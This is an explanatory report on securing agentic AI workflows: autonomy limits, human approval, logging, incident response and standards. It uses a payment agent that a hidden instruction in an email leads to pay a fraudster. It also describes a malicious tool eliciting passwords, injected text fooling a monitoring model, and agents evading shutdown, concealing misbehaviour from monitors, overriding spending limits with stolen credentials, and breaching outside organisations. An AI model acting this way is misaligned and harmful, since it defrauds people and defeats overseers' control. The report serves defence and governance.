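No common rule determines who is responsible for the security of a workflow that several firms share. If the payment firm's agent sends 840 euros to the fraudster, the payment firm can point to a valid instruction from the company, and the company can argue that the payment firm should have questioned a new account. The firm that supplies the mail agent's model might reply that its customer chose to connect email to payments. The Better Identity Coalition asked for durable records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did, so that organisations can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility. Such records would help a court or an insurer, but the firms would still need a contract that states who checks the account and who covers the loss if nobody checks it. NIST's proposed overlay for multi-agent systems would be a natural place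 for guidance on this, but NIST has not published any controls for it.

There is also no agreed way to limit a cascade of handoffs. Attenuation keeps each agent's authority from growing, but it doesn't limit their combined authority. If an orchestrator and every agent below it can each assign work to three more agents, four rounds of handoffs produce 81 agents at the lowest level. If each of those 81 may spend up to 1,000 euros, together they can spend 81,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. The company could set a maximum number of handoffs and a total budget for the whole job. But an A2A task has no standard field for either, so an outside agent that passes work on has no standard way to learn how much of the budget remains.

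Some engineers use circuit breakers, which stop requests to a component after a certain number of errors. They work well when a service has crashed, but a fraudulent payment doesn't trigger them because it goes through without an error. To catch fraud, the company would have to count something else, such as the number of new bank accounts it pays in a day. If the payments are spread across several payment firms, each firm may see only one of those accounts.

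Finally, the system can change while it runs. At Eon, a customer's administrator can paste in the web address and credentials of an outside agent, and the next question may go to that agent without any change to Eon's code. An assessor's list of components would be out of date within minutes. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents crossed between systems that nobody had connected for them. Months earlier, the Cybersecurity Coalition had told NIST that managing agents properly requires understanding how they could move between systems, as well as what they may access.

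For planned connections, the company can approve each Agent Card first and block the agent if the card later changes, as it does with tool descriptions. But A2A hides the agent's internals, so the payment firm could replace the model or hand the work to a subcontractor without changing the card. The company would learn of this only if its contract required the payment firm to report it.

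## Limiting autonomy and placing human approval

Even when a company knows which agent is acting and for whom, it must decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. For the payment agent, the company has to set three limits. The first is which systems the agent can connect to, such as the payment tool but not the mailbox. The second is what it may do in those systems, such as paying approved invoices but not editing supplier records. The third is how long it may continue without a person, which the company can measure in minutes, tool calls or euros.

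Security frameworks often merge these limits. OWASP's "excessive agency" covers all three. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), groups them into "action-space", which combines an agent's reach and its permitted actions, and "autonomy", which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. Separating all three is useful because companies enforce them in different places. A network rule limits reach and a rule in the payment tool limits actions, but neither stops an agent from making permitted payments for hours without anyone checking them.

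GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small failure of this kind at an Australian gym. An AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The assistant needed access to the booking system but not the ability to change other customers' entries, and its user might well have refused if it had asked before removing someone.

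### Least agency

OWASP's principle of least agency extends least privilege from access to autonomy. TechRepublic describes it as granting agents only the "minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". For example, two payment agents might have identical credentials, but one pays the invoices that a clerk selects, while the other decides overnight which invoices are due and pays them. Least privilege doesn't distinguish between them because their access is the same, but under least agency the overnight agent is allowed only if the task requires that extra autonomy.

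OWASP's principle of minimum autonomy is harder to apply than least privilege. An administrator can test a permission by removing it and checking whether the job still runs. But almost any job still runs if a person approves every step, so the principle, read literally, would allow no autonomy at all. OWASP leaves the company to weigh the approver's time against the possible harm.

A practical approach is to remove choices the agent doesn't need. IMDA recommends building a fixed procedure into the workflow instead of describing it in the agent's instructions. In the invoice example, an ordinary program could fetch the invoice, compare it with the purchase order and request the payment, and the model would only read the document. Bank of Singapore set similar limits on a system that drafts memos about the source of clients' wealth. Its agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers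 them. They extract, draft and check text, but people make the decisions.

### Scales of autonomy

Singapore's framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, people only observe the agent or audit its actions afterwards. The levels draw on a five-level scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

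Amazon's cloud business published an Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix in November 2025. The matrix sorts systems into four scopes, from no agency to full agency, and suggests security measures for each. *Least Agency Principle*, an explanatory web page, uses it to distinguish agency from autonomy. Two companies in Singapore's case studies, Dayos, which automates IT support, and the drug company MSD, have gone further and tied levels to their own internal rules.

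| Scale | What it grades | Levels | What follows from a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Human involvement | Four | No fixed set of controls |
| Amazon's matrix | The agent system | Four | Suggested controls |
| Dayos | The type of support ticket | Three | Full automation with biweekly audits, an engineer's approval, or no action by the agent |
| MSD | The agent's permissions, data and oversight | Five | Lighter or heavier review before use, with automatic enforcement of rules planned for the highest levels |

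None of these is a standard that requires particular controls at a particular level of autonomy. Singapore's framework is voluntary, Amazon's matrix is a vendor's advice, and the other two bind only the companies that wrote them. NIST's overlay for agents, still unpublished, could link controls to levels of autonomy.

A level of autonomy would be a poor basis for requirements by itself, because it leaves out what the agent can access and do. An agent that summarises public web pages unattended may be safer than one that pays invoices with approval. Dayos avoids this problem by grading tasks instead of agents. It scored every type of ticket on how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets are in the automated tier, 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not handle the remaining 10%, such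 as changes to security settings.

The scores still depend on judgment. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible and automates them. But if an impostor obtains a password reset, cancelling it later won't recover any files the impostor has already copied.

### What official guidance requires

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. That month, CISA (2026) also announced joint guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is more restrictive than Singapore's framework.

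| Question | Singapore's framework | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks suit an agent? | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can tolerate | Only low-risk and non-sensitive ones |
| Who decides when a person must approve? | The organisation, and users may add limits of their own | System designers or operators, never the agent |
| Which actions need approval? | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual ones, with payments as an example | High-impact ones, with system resets, outbound network traffic and deletion of critical records as examples of where to place checkpoints |
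| What if approval is unavailable or the case is unclear? | Refuse the action if nobody can approve it | Stop and escalate to a person in uncertain cases |
| How may autonomy grow? | Through gradual release to more users, tools and systems | In phases, with autonomy withdrawn after failures |

Read literally, the joint guidance would rule out the payment agent, because moving money is not a low-risk task. Yet it also sets rules for approving high-impact actions. Those rules are consistent with a limit to low-risk tasks if the approvals are meant to keep an agent from moving beyond such tasks, which designers should prevent under the guidance. Singapore's framework is more useful to a company that has already decided to let an agent pay invoices.

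The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. The agents' agreement is useful only if they check different evidence, for example if one reads the invoice and another reads the supplier record.

The Australian government has also issued an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. The Digital Transformation Agency states in the addendum that government agencies must keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In common usage, a human in the loop approves actions before they happen, while a human on the loop monitors them and can intervene. The addendum also calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, so it is unclear how binding the "must"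 is.

Several companies that answered NIST's request for information wanted oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Wallsten and Lam name ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, and cite Docusign's scenario of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. Docusign sells software for signing contracts, so it would benefit if checkpoints were required, but the scenario is fair because a renewal can be within an agent's permissions and still be large enough to deserve a person's attention.

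### Approval fatigue

NIST warned in its August 2026 post that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compared the problem to a login attack in which someone with a stolen password triggers repeated confirmation requests until the victim approves one. An agent can create the same habit without an attacker, because its user has to keep clicking "allow" to get the work done. The log then shows that the user approved actions they never considered.

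Suppose the company's agents make 400 tool calls a day and a clerk spends 15 seconds approving each one. That takes 100 minutes, and 15 seconds is too short to check a bank account against a contract. If only 2% of the calls could have serious consequences, she could review just those eight. Spending five minutes on each would take 40 minutes and give her time to phone the supplier whenever an account is new.

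This works only if the company's software picks out the right eight calls. If it recognised 95% of the serious calls and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would miss 0.4 serious calls a day, or about 100 over 250 working days. The clerk would receive about 27 requests a day, fewer than eight of them serious, so she would still spend most of her time approving harmless calls.

Selective review can still catch more bad calls than reviewing everything. Let s be the share of bad calls that the software sends to the clerk, and c the share of those that she stops. The company then stops s × c of all bad calls. Reviewing everything raises s to 1 but probably lowers c. For example, the clerk might stop 80% of the bad calls she sees when she reviews everything and 85% when she reviews selectively. If the software sends her 95% of bad calls, selective review stops about 81% of them all (0.95 × 0.85),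 compared with 80% under full review. An attacker can remove this advantage by making his calls look routine, which lowers s for the calls that matter most.

Whether human approval catches a problem therefore depends on the rule that triggers it. If the company reviews only payments above 1,000 euros, the fraudster's 840-euro payment goes through without review. If it reviews every payment to a new account, the clerk sees the fraud, unless an earlier change to the supplier record was treated as routine data entry and made the fraudster's account look familiar. The gym booking would probably have passed as low-risk too, because the harm came from how the assistant carried it out.

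Reusing old approvals carries a similar risk. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, lets developers permanently approve a type of command for a project. In a case study in Singapore's framework, a developer approves a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes a file. CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for fresh approval when it detects the addition, but this again depends on software identifying which changes matter.

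### Requests for user input through MCP

The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool's server ask the user for information during a task. A payment server might ask a clerk which of two invoices she means. NIST considers this useful for keeping an agent on course, but warns that it can also be used to request passwords. A malicious PDF tool could ask the clerk for her payment login "to finish processing", and she might comply because she has answered a dozen harmless questions that day. An agent with the password could then log in as her.

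MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a malicious server can request it anyway. The company can have the agent's software block requests that mention passwords, although a reworded request might get past the filter. IMDA recommends letting the user take control when she must enter sensitive data. She could then type her password on the payment firm's own login page, where the agent can't read it.

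### Whether reviewers catch bad actions

NIST supports its warning with the comparison to login requests, not with measurements of how often people miss an agent's mistakes. Singapore's framework suggests that companies measure how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the clerk approves everything or that the agent is usually right. Approving a bank transfer in two seconds is stronger evidence that she didn't check the account, though a slow response doesn't prove that she did.

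The company could get a clearer answer by occasionally sending the clerk false payment requests, which the payment tool would never carry out, and counting how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The company would need many such tests, since a clerk who caught 20 out of 20 planted requests could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

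An agent's confident explanation can also mislead the clerk. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. A good approval screen would therefore take its facts from company records. It would show, beside the agent's request for 840 euros, that the requested account differs from the one on file.

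### Approving a plan in advance

Companies can also reduce the number of approvals by setting limits before the work starts, but this is harder when the task changes. Suppose the employee approves a plan to fetch invoice 2291, compare it with the purchase order and pay 840 euros. Partway through, the agent finds that the supplier has replaced the invoice with a corrected one for 910 euros.

NIST's August post mentions approved "flight plans" as one answer to consent fatigue. A person reviews the planned steps once, and software outside the model allows only those steps. The approval must apply to a fixed version of the plan, or the agent could change the plan afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions, which would reveal such a change.

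A strict plan blocks the payment of 910 euros until the employee approves again. This is safe, but if invoices change often, she will soon face constant requests again. A looser plan to "pay the supplier's current invoice" allows the correction, but also any forged correction from the fraudster. The company could instead set a tolerance in advance, such as 10% above the approved amount. This would cover the 8.3% increase in the new invoice, as long as the payment still goes to the account on file.

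The facts behind a plan can change after approval, even if its steps stay the same. The joint guidance warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. If someone marks the invoice as disputed an hour after the employee approves the plan, the payment tool will detect the dispute only if it rechecks the record just before paying.

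### Spending and time limits

A spending limit can be set without predicting the agent's steps. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses one for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. A hardware-protected environment checks the agent's actions against the authorisation and blocks those outside it.

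In the invoice example, a limit of 1,000 euros per payment lets the agent pay the corrected invoice without alerting anyone to the change. If the agent has already paid 840 euros, it could also pay the full 910, because each payment is below the limit. A limit of 1,000 euros for the whole task would stop the second payment, but the supplier would still be owed 70 euros, and a person would have to sort that out.

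Limits on time or attempts contain a stuck agent. The joint guidance recommends rate limits that can interrupt long-running tasks, and the Singaporean company Cyber Sierra ends a run if its agent fails to produce an acceptable answer within three attempts. A time limit can expire while the payment agent waits for the employee to approve the new amount. Pausing the time limit avoids this, but the agent may then resume with information that is hours old.

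### Reversible actions

The payment agent could schedule the transfer for 17:00 instead of sending it at once. This gives the employee time to notice the corrected invoice and cancel the transfer, without having to approve every step. The joint guidance advises organisations to classify actions by reversibility as well as impact, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency while the technology matures.

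However, reversing one step may leave others in place. If the agent has already emailed the supplier that 840 euros is on its way, cancelling the transfer doesn't recall the email, and the supplier may have shipped the next order because of it. IMDA notes that changes are harder to undo when they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The company can reduce this problem by holding the email until the payment is final. For longer tasks, it needs a record of which steps depend on which, so someone can undo them in the right order.

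### Stop mechanisms

A stop mechanism should work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. An instruction to stop is only text in the model's context, and the joint guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The company can instead block the agent's calls at the gateway, revoke its credentials or end its process. The Digital Transformation Agency asks for kill switches to be mapped to operational controls, so that each has a defined effect.

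Stopping an agent midway can itself cause errors. Someone might halt the payment agent after the bank has sent the 840 euros but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts with the corrected invoice, it may find no record of the payment and send the full 910. Outside an emergency, it is safer to refuse new actions, let the current payment finish and record the result before restarting the agent. Any task the agent has already handed to the payment firm's agent may continue, so the company has to cancel it separately.

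## Logging, incident definitions and response

Once someone has stopped the payment agent, the company has to find out how 840 euros reached the fraudster and whether other payments went the same way. If it depends on the payment firm's access log, it may have only this:

```text
2026-11-12 10:04:31  credential=finance-dept  action=pay
amount=840 EUR  account=FRAUDSTER-ACCOUNT  status=OK
```

Every item in the log entry is correct, but four clerks and an agent share the credential, and nothing in the entry links it to the email.

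### What the record has to contain

To reconstruct the payment, an investigator needs answers to six questions.

| Question | A full record of the payment | The payment firm's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Employee 17, at 09:58 | Missing |
| What acted? | The payment agent, run 14, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Only the shared credential |
| With what authority? | The token's identifier, its limits and the actors it names | Missing |
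| What did it rely on? | An account number from email 5512, passed on by the mail agent and the orchestrator | Missing |
| What did it call? | `pay_invoice` with all its arguments, and the gateway's decision | The amount and account |
| What happened? | The bank's confirmation number | "OK" |

The first three answers lead to an employee, an orchestrator and a payment agent that all had permission to do what they did. Only the fourth answer, which the actor claims in a token don't record, leads to the fraudster. It also lets the company search for other payments that relied on the same email.

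No single system has all six. The authorization server holds the token's limits, the orchestrator's software holds the record of which email the number came from, and the payment firm holds the result. Each has to attach the same job identifier to its entries. If the orchestrator's software drops the email's identifier when it passes on a summary, nobody can reliably restore the link to that email later.

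The record should also include refused calls. If the gateway had rejected three other accounts before allowing a fourth, the successful entry alone would look routine. Logging every call produces a lot of data. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 prompts. These figures come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article the company sponsored. A log of only the prompts would have had about one entry for every ten commands.

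Some of that data is sensitive. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the private information in them. The company could keep only identifiers and hashes in the main log and store the emails separately, with tighter access. It would still have to keep the emails, because investigators couldn't recover the hidden line from a hash of a deleted message.

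### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence, even unintentionally. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old log files. The gateway and the payment tool should therefore write the log entries and send them to a store that the agent has no credentials to access.

The store can also make later changes detectable by chaining the entries together. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is a hash function, the store calculates:

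hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate those hashes or delete the most recent entries. To detect this, the company has to regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the store's administrators can't alter.

A chain protects entries only after the store has received them. If the payment agent reports where the account number came from and is wrong, the log will preserve the error. Software outside the model therefore has to record the origin.

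### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

When asked why it paid, the payment agent might answer that the account matched the supplier record. But the model has no reliable access to the computation that produced the earlier call. If the log contains no lookup of the supplier record, the answer is false, even if it sounds reasonable. The hidden line could even have included instructions on what to answer.

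The explanation can still suggest where to look. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA advise operators to keep reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. But they also want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family, the National Law Review reports.

A controlled replay gives better evidence. The company could run the payment job 20 times in a test system with the original email, and 20 times with the hidden line removed. If the agent tried to pay the fraudster in 14 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the line very probably caused the payment. One replay would prove little, because an agent can act differently on the same input. Participants in NIST's workshop named this variability as an obstacle to forensic work, according to ExecutiveGov. The test also requires the same version of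 the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

### When an authorised agent causes the harm

Before responding, an organisation has to decide whether it has had an incident. NIST's current guidance, SP 800-61r3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It uses the definition in US statute (44 U.S.C. § 3552), under which an incident either jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

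The fraudster's payment fits, because fraud is illegal and an outsider tampered with what the agent relied on. An agent paying a disputed invoice without outside influence is harder to fit, because an authorised payment does not meet the first test. The second test might apply if the company had a policy against paying disputed invoices, but that would normally be an accounting rule, and acceptable-use policies are mostly written for staff.

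According to Wallsten and Lam's summary, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal security statute and SP 800-61 do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. This matters because a company's response plan, insurance and duty to notify others may all depend on whether something counts as an incident.

Other critics criticise the response procedure. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, argued in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the May workshop that every phase from preparation to review needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organisation that can't tell how far a failure extends may shut down far more than it needs to. The company in the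 invoice example might stop all payments for a week because it can't identify which ones relied on a bad email.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61. It is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The disputed invoice would belong in Part B. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover records of where data came from. According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for these changes.

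### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published version 1.0 of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA specified agents that are still "pre-deployment" and have reduced safeguards.

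| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent, with monitoring of the model, harness, host and network |
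| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Monitors and logs that agents can't reach, and simulated attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserved model weights, test environments, logs and refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Automatic stops, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted versions, and testing every safeguard before restarting |
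| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Reports that the law requires, then voluntary ones to NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Anyone who has handled a security breach would recognize most of these practices, but the agencies have adapted several to agents. The "harness" in practice 3 is the agent's scaffolding. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. For example, the company could leave a fake supplier login in a folder outside the payment agent's task and raise an alarm whenever anything uses that login.

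Practice 4 treats a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If a second model reads the payment agent's log to look for fraud, an instruction in that log could cause the second model to report that it found none.

Practice 7 includes "training-safe recovery", for incidents that happen while a developer is still training the model. The agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the model's misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect in future. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may train it to conceal misbehaviour rather than behave well, because misbehaviour that the monitor misses goes unpenalised.

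A company that only uses agents can follow many of these practices, but it can't preserve the weights of a model that runs on a supplier's servers. It would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep that evidence. Participants in the May workshop likewise wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

### What "uninstructed" leaves out

The practices centre on a new term, the control incident. This is an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep people in control. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas in a conventional incident a system or its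 information is the target. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An action caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore counts as instructed. The table applies both definitions to the payment agent, but the agencies have not ruled on these cases.

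| Case | Incident under the statute? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden line makes the agent pay the fraudster | Yes | No, because an adversary directed the payment |
| The agent breaks a rule against paying disputed invoices, with no outside influence | Only if the rule counts as a security or acceptable-use policy | Yes, if the payment is significant |
| The agent finds the finance director's credential and uses it to exceed its own limit | Yes | Yes |
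| A gateway blocks the agent's attempt to use that credential | Probably, as a threatened violation | Probably a near miss |
| The agent pays a disputed invoice because nobody recorded the dispute | No | Doubtful, because the agent was following its instructions |

The fraud in this example is therefore not a control incident. The exclusion is sensible because it isolates the cases where an agent departed from its task by itself. Those cases may call for changes to how a developer trains the model, while an injection calls for better protection against hostile content. The excluded cases are still ordinary cybersecurity incidents, with existing procedures and reporting duties.

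The classification depends on a cause that may take weeks to establish. According to Lebanon24's summary of his article, BeyondTrust's expert objected that an agent's intent is usually unknown while an incident is under way. Investigators have only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. If the company never finds the hidden line, it may report the fraud as a control incident. A developer could also blame an injection too readily and leave a real control incident out of its reports. Both errors would distort any count that NIST compiles from voluntary reports. Whatever the cause, the company should first stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence, and classify the event later.

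### Laboratories and the organisations their agents reach

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argued in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and left their victims exposed. He counted roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimated that the real number was probably more than 80. About half reached an outside party. The organisations affected included Hugging Face, the Medicare portal of Services Australia and the US State Department, and none was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

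The agencies say, in a sentence he quotes, that the practices may also apply to deployers, so he overstates the point when he writes that the document names only organisations training or evaluating agents as its audience. Third parties also benefit directly from practice 8, under which laboratories should notify them and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. But he is right that the practices give an organisation in Hugging Face's position little to do except wait for that notice. By his account, practice 6.4 covers only credentials "under the organization's control", so a victim has to revoke its own.

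His second criticism, that the monitoring layers leave out identity, is correct. The four layers are the model, harness, host and network. Records of logins, permission grants and tokens are not a layer of their own, although they are often the best evidence an outside organisation has, because its own systems write them and the agent doesn't. Elsewhere, however, the agencies recommend minimal access and revoking any credentials an agent has obtained. As ExecutiveGov noted, they also refer to NIST IR 8587, the guidance on protecting identity tokens. BeyondTrust's expert considered identity the strongest part of the document, though the agencies rarely use the word. Mitiga and BeyondTrust sell security products, so each has a commercial reason to emphasise the records its customers pay it to protect or analyse.

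Identity records would help most when an agent uses a credential it shouldn't have. If the payment agent logged in as the finance director, the company's identity provider would show an unexpected login. But in the invoice fraud, those records would show the right agent using the right token. The May workshop similarly concluded that identity monitoring, like network monitoring, may miss prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents. A company therefore needs identity records in addition to all four layers.

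The strongest evidence in the TechRadar article concerns delay. Anthropic said a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. An organisation that deletes logs after 90 days, which the article calls typical, would have had six days left to save evidence in the Australian case. In Google's case, it would have deleted the first logs about a month before the confirmation.

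Such cases appear to be rare. According to Lebanon24, one laboratory reported six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. That count includes only the incidents the laboratory found, and the delays suggest that finding them can take months. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours start when a supplier discovers an incident, as is common in such rules, the bill would speed up reporting but not detection. Organisations whose systems agents might reach therefore have reason to keep their login and access logs for much longer than 90 days.

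## International and European standards and what they can certify

The company in the invoice example can't inspect the agent that the payment firm runs, so it may ask for a certificate before connecting to it. The certificate's value depends on what the assessor examined. The best-known security certificates are based on management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation works, such as how it assesses risks. A product or system standard would instead set requirements for the agent itself, such as what it must do when it receives an unknown account number.

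### Certifying the payment firm

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. To be certified, the payment firm would have to:

1. decide which services and systems the certificate covers
2. list its security risks, rate them and decide how to treat each one
3. compare its safeguards with the 93 in the standard's annex, and justify any it leaves out
4. run the resulting programme, audit it internally and have senior managers review it
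5. hire a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records.

Certificates are issued by certification bodies rather than by ISO, and national accreditation bodies approve those certification bodies. The payment firm pays for the audit. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each year between full ones.

Some of the 93 safeguards apply directly to the payment agent, including those on access rights, logging and suppliers. An auditor checking who can use the payment credential might discover that an agent shares it with four clerks. But the payment firm sets its own criteria for accepting risks. It could list the risk that the agent pays the wrong account, rate it as unlikely, have a manager accept it and still conform to the standard. It could also leave the agent out of the certificate's scope.

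ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same method to AI. The payment firm would need an AI policy, an AI risk assessment and an assessment of how its agent could affect people, such as a supplier who goes unpaid. The standard's annex has 38 controls, which cover testing, event logs and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An auditor would expect the firm to test the agent before release, but the firm chooses the tests and the pass mark. It could check that the agent reads the amount correctly on 500 invoices, none of which contains a hidden line.

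Zeltser makes the same distinction in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writing that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system and not the agent's behaviour. Two firms could therefore hold identical certificates even if only one firm's agent obeys the fraudster. The certificates still have some value, because a firm that assigns owners to its systems and reviews its failures is more likely to fix the problem after the first fraud.

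### ISO/IEC 27090 on attacks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on threats to AI systems, in October 2026. Its official scope includes "descriptions of how to detect and mitigate such threats", according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry. IsecT's guide, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each.

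The standard offers guidance and sets no requirements, so the payment firm can't be certified against it. It could still make an ISO/IEC 27001 audit more demanding, because an auditor can ask why the firm's list of risks omits an attack that ISO describes. The standard's official scope and main clause titles don't mention agents, tool calls or delegation.

IsecT points out that the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks and largely leaves out design flaws and accidents. The standard would therefore barely cover an agent that pays a disputed invoice without any outside influence.

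### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI, a European standards body, published requirements for AI systems themselves in April 2025. The technical specification, TS 104 223, sets out 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). A revised version became a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

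ETSI's European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. It doesn't mention AI agents, tool calls or delegation, but several of its provisions would still apply to the payment agent. Those in the table are all requirements, which ETSI marks with "shall".

| Provision | What the payment firm would have to do | What remains open |
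|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6: permissions on other systems "only provided as required for functionality" | Give the agent access to payments but not to supplier records | Whether the agent may pay any account or only a confirmed one |
| 5.1.2-2: systems designed to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | Plan for hidden instructions | How many attacks may succeed |
| 5.1.4-3: technical measures to support human oversight, where oversight is a risk control | Build and verify the approval screen | Which payments need approval |
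| 5.4.2-1: logs of "system and user actions" | Record the agent's calls | Where the account number came from |

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most relevant to agents, but it treats permissions as belonging to the AI system. It has no rule for an agent that acts on an employee's authority, so a payment agent with a limit of 1,000 euros could conform even when acting for a clerk who may spend only 500.

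ETSI also refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms. A customer could ask for this assessment in a contract, but it would carry no special weight under the EU's AI Act, because the catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), does not link EN 304 223 to any EU directive or regulation.

### The cybersecurity draft for Article 15

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing a standard to support that requirement. Their draft, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, and the German public enquiry ran until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry from the summer, forecasts publication on 12 January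 2027.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), covers five problems in detail: poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Threats specific to generative AI get one section of about a page. Agents, tool calls and delegation don't appear in the scope or the contents list. But the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input", fits the fraudster's email exactly.

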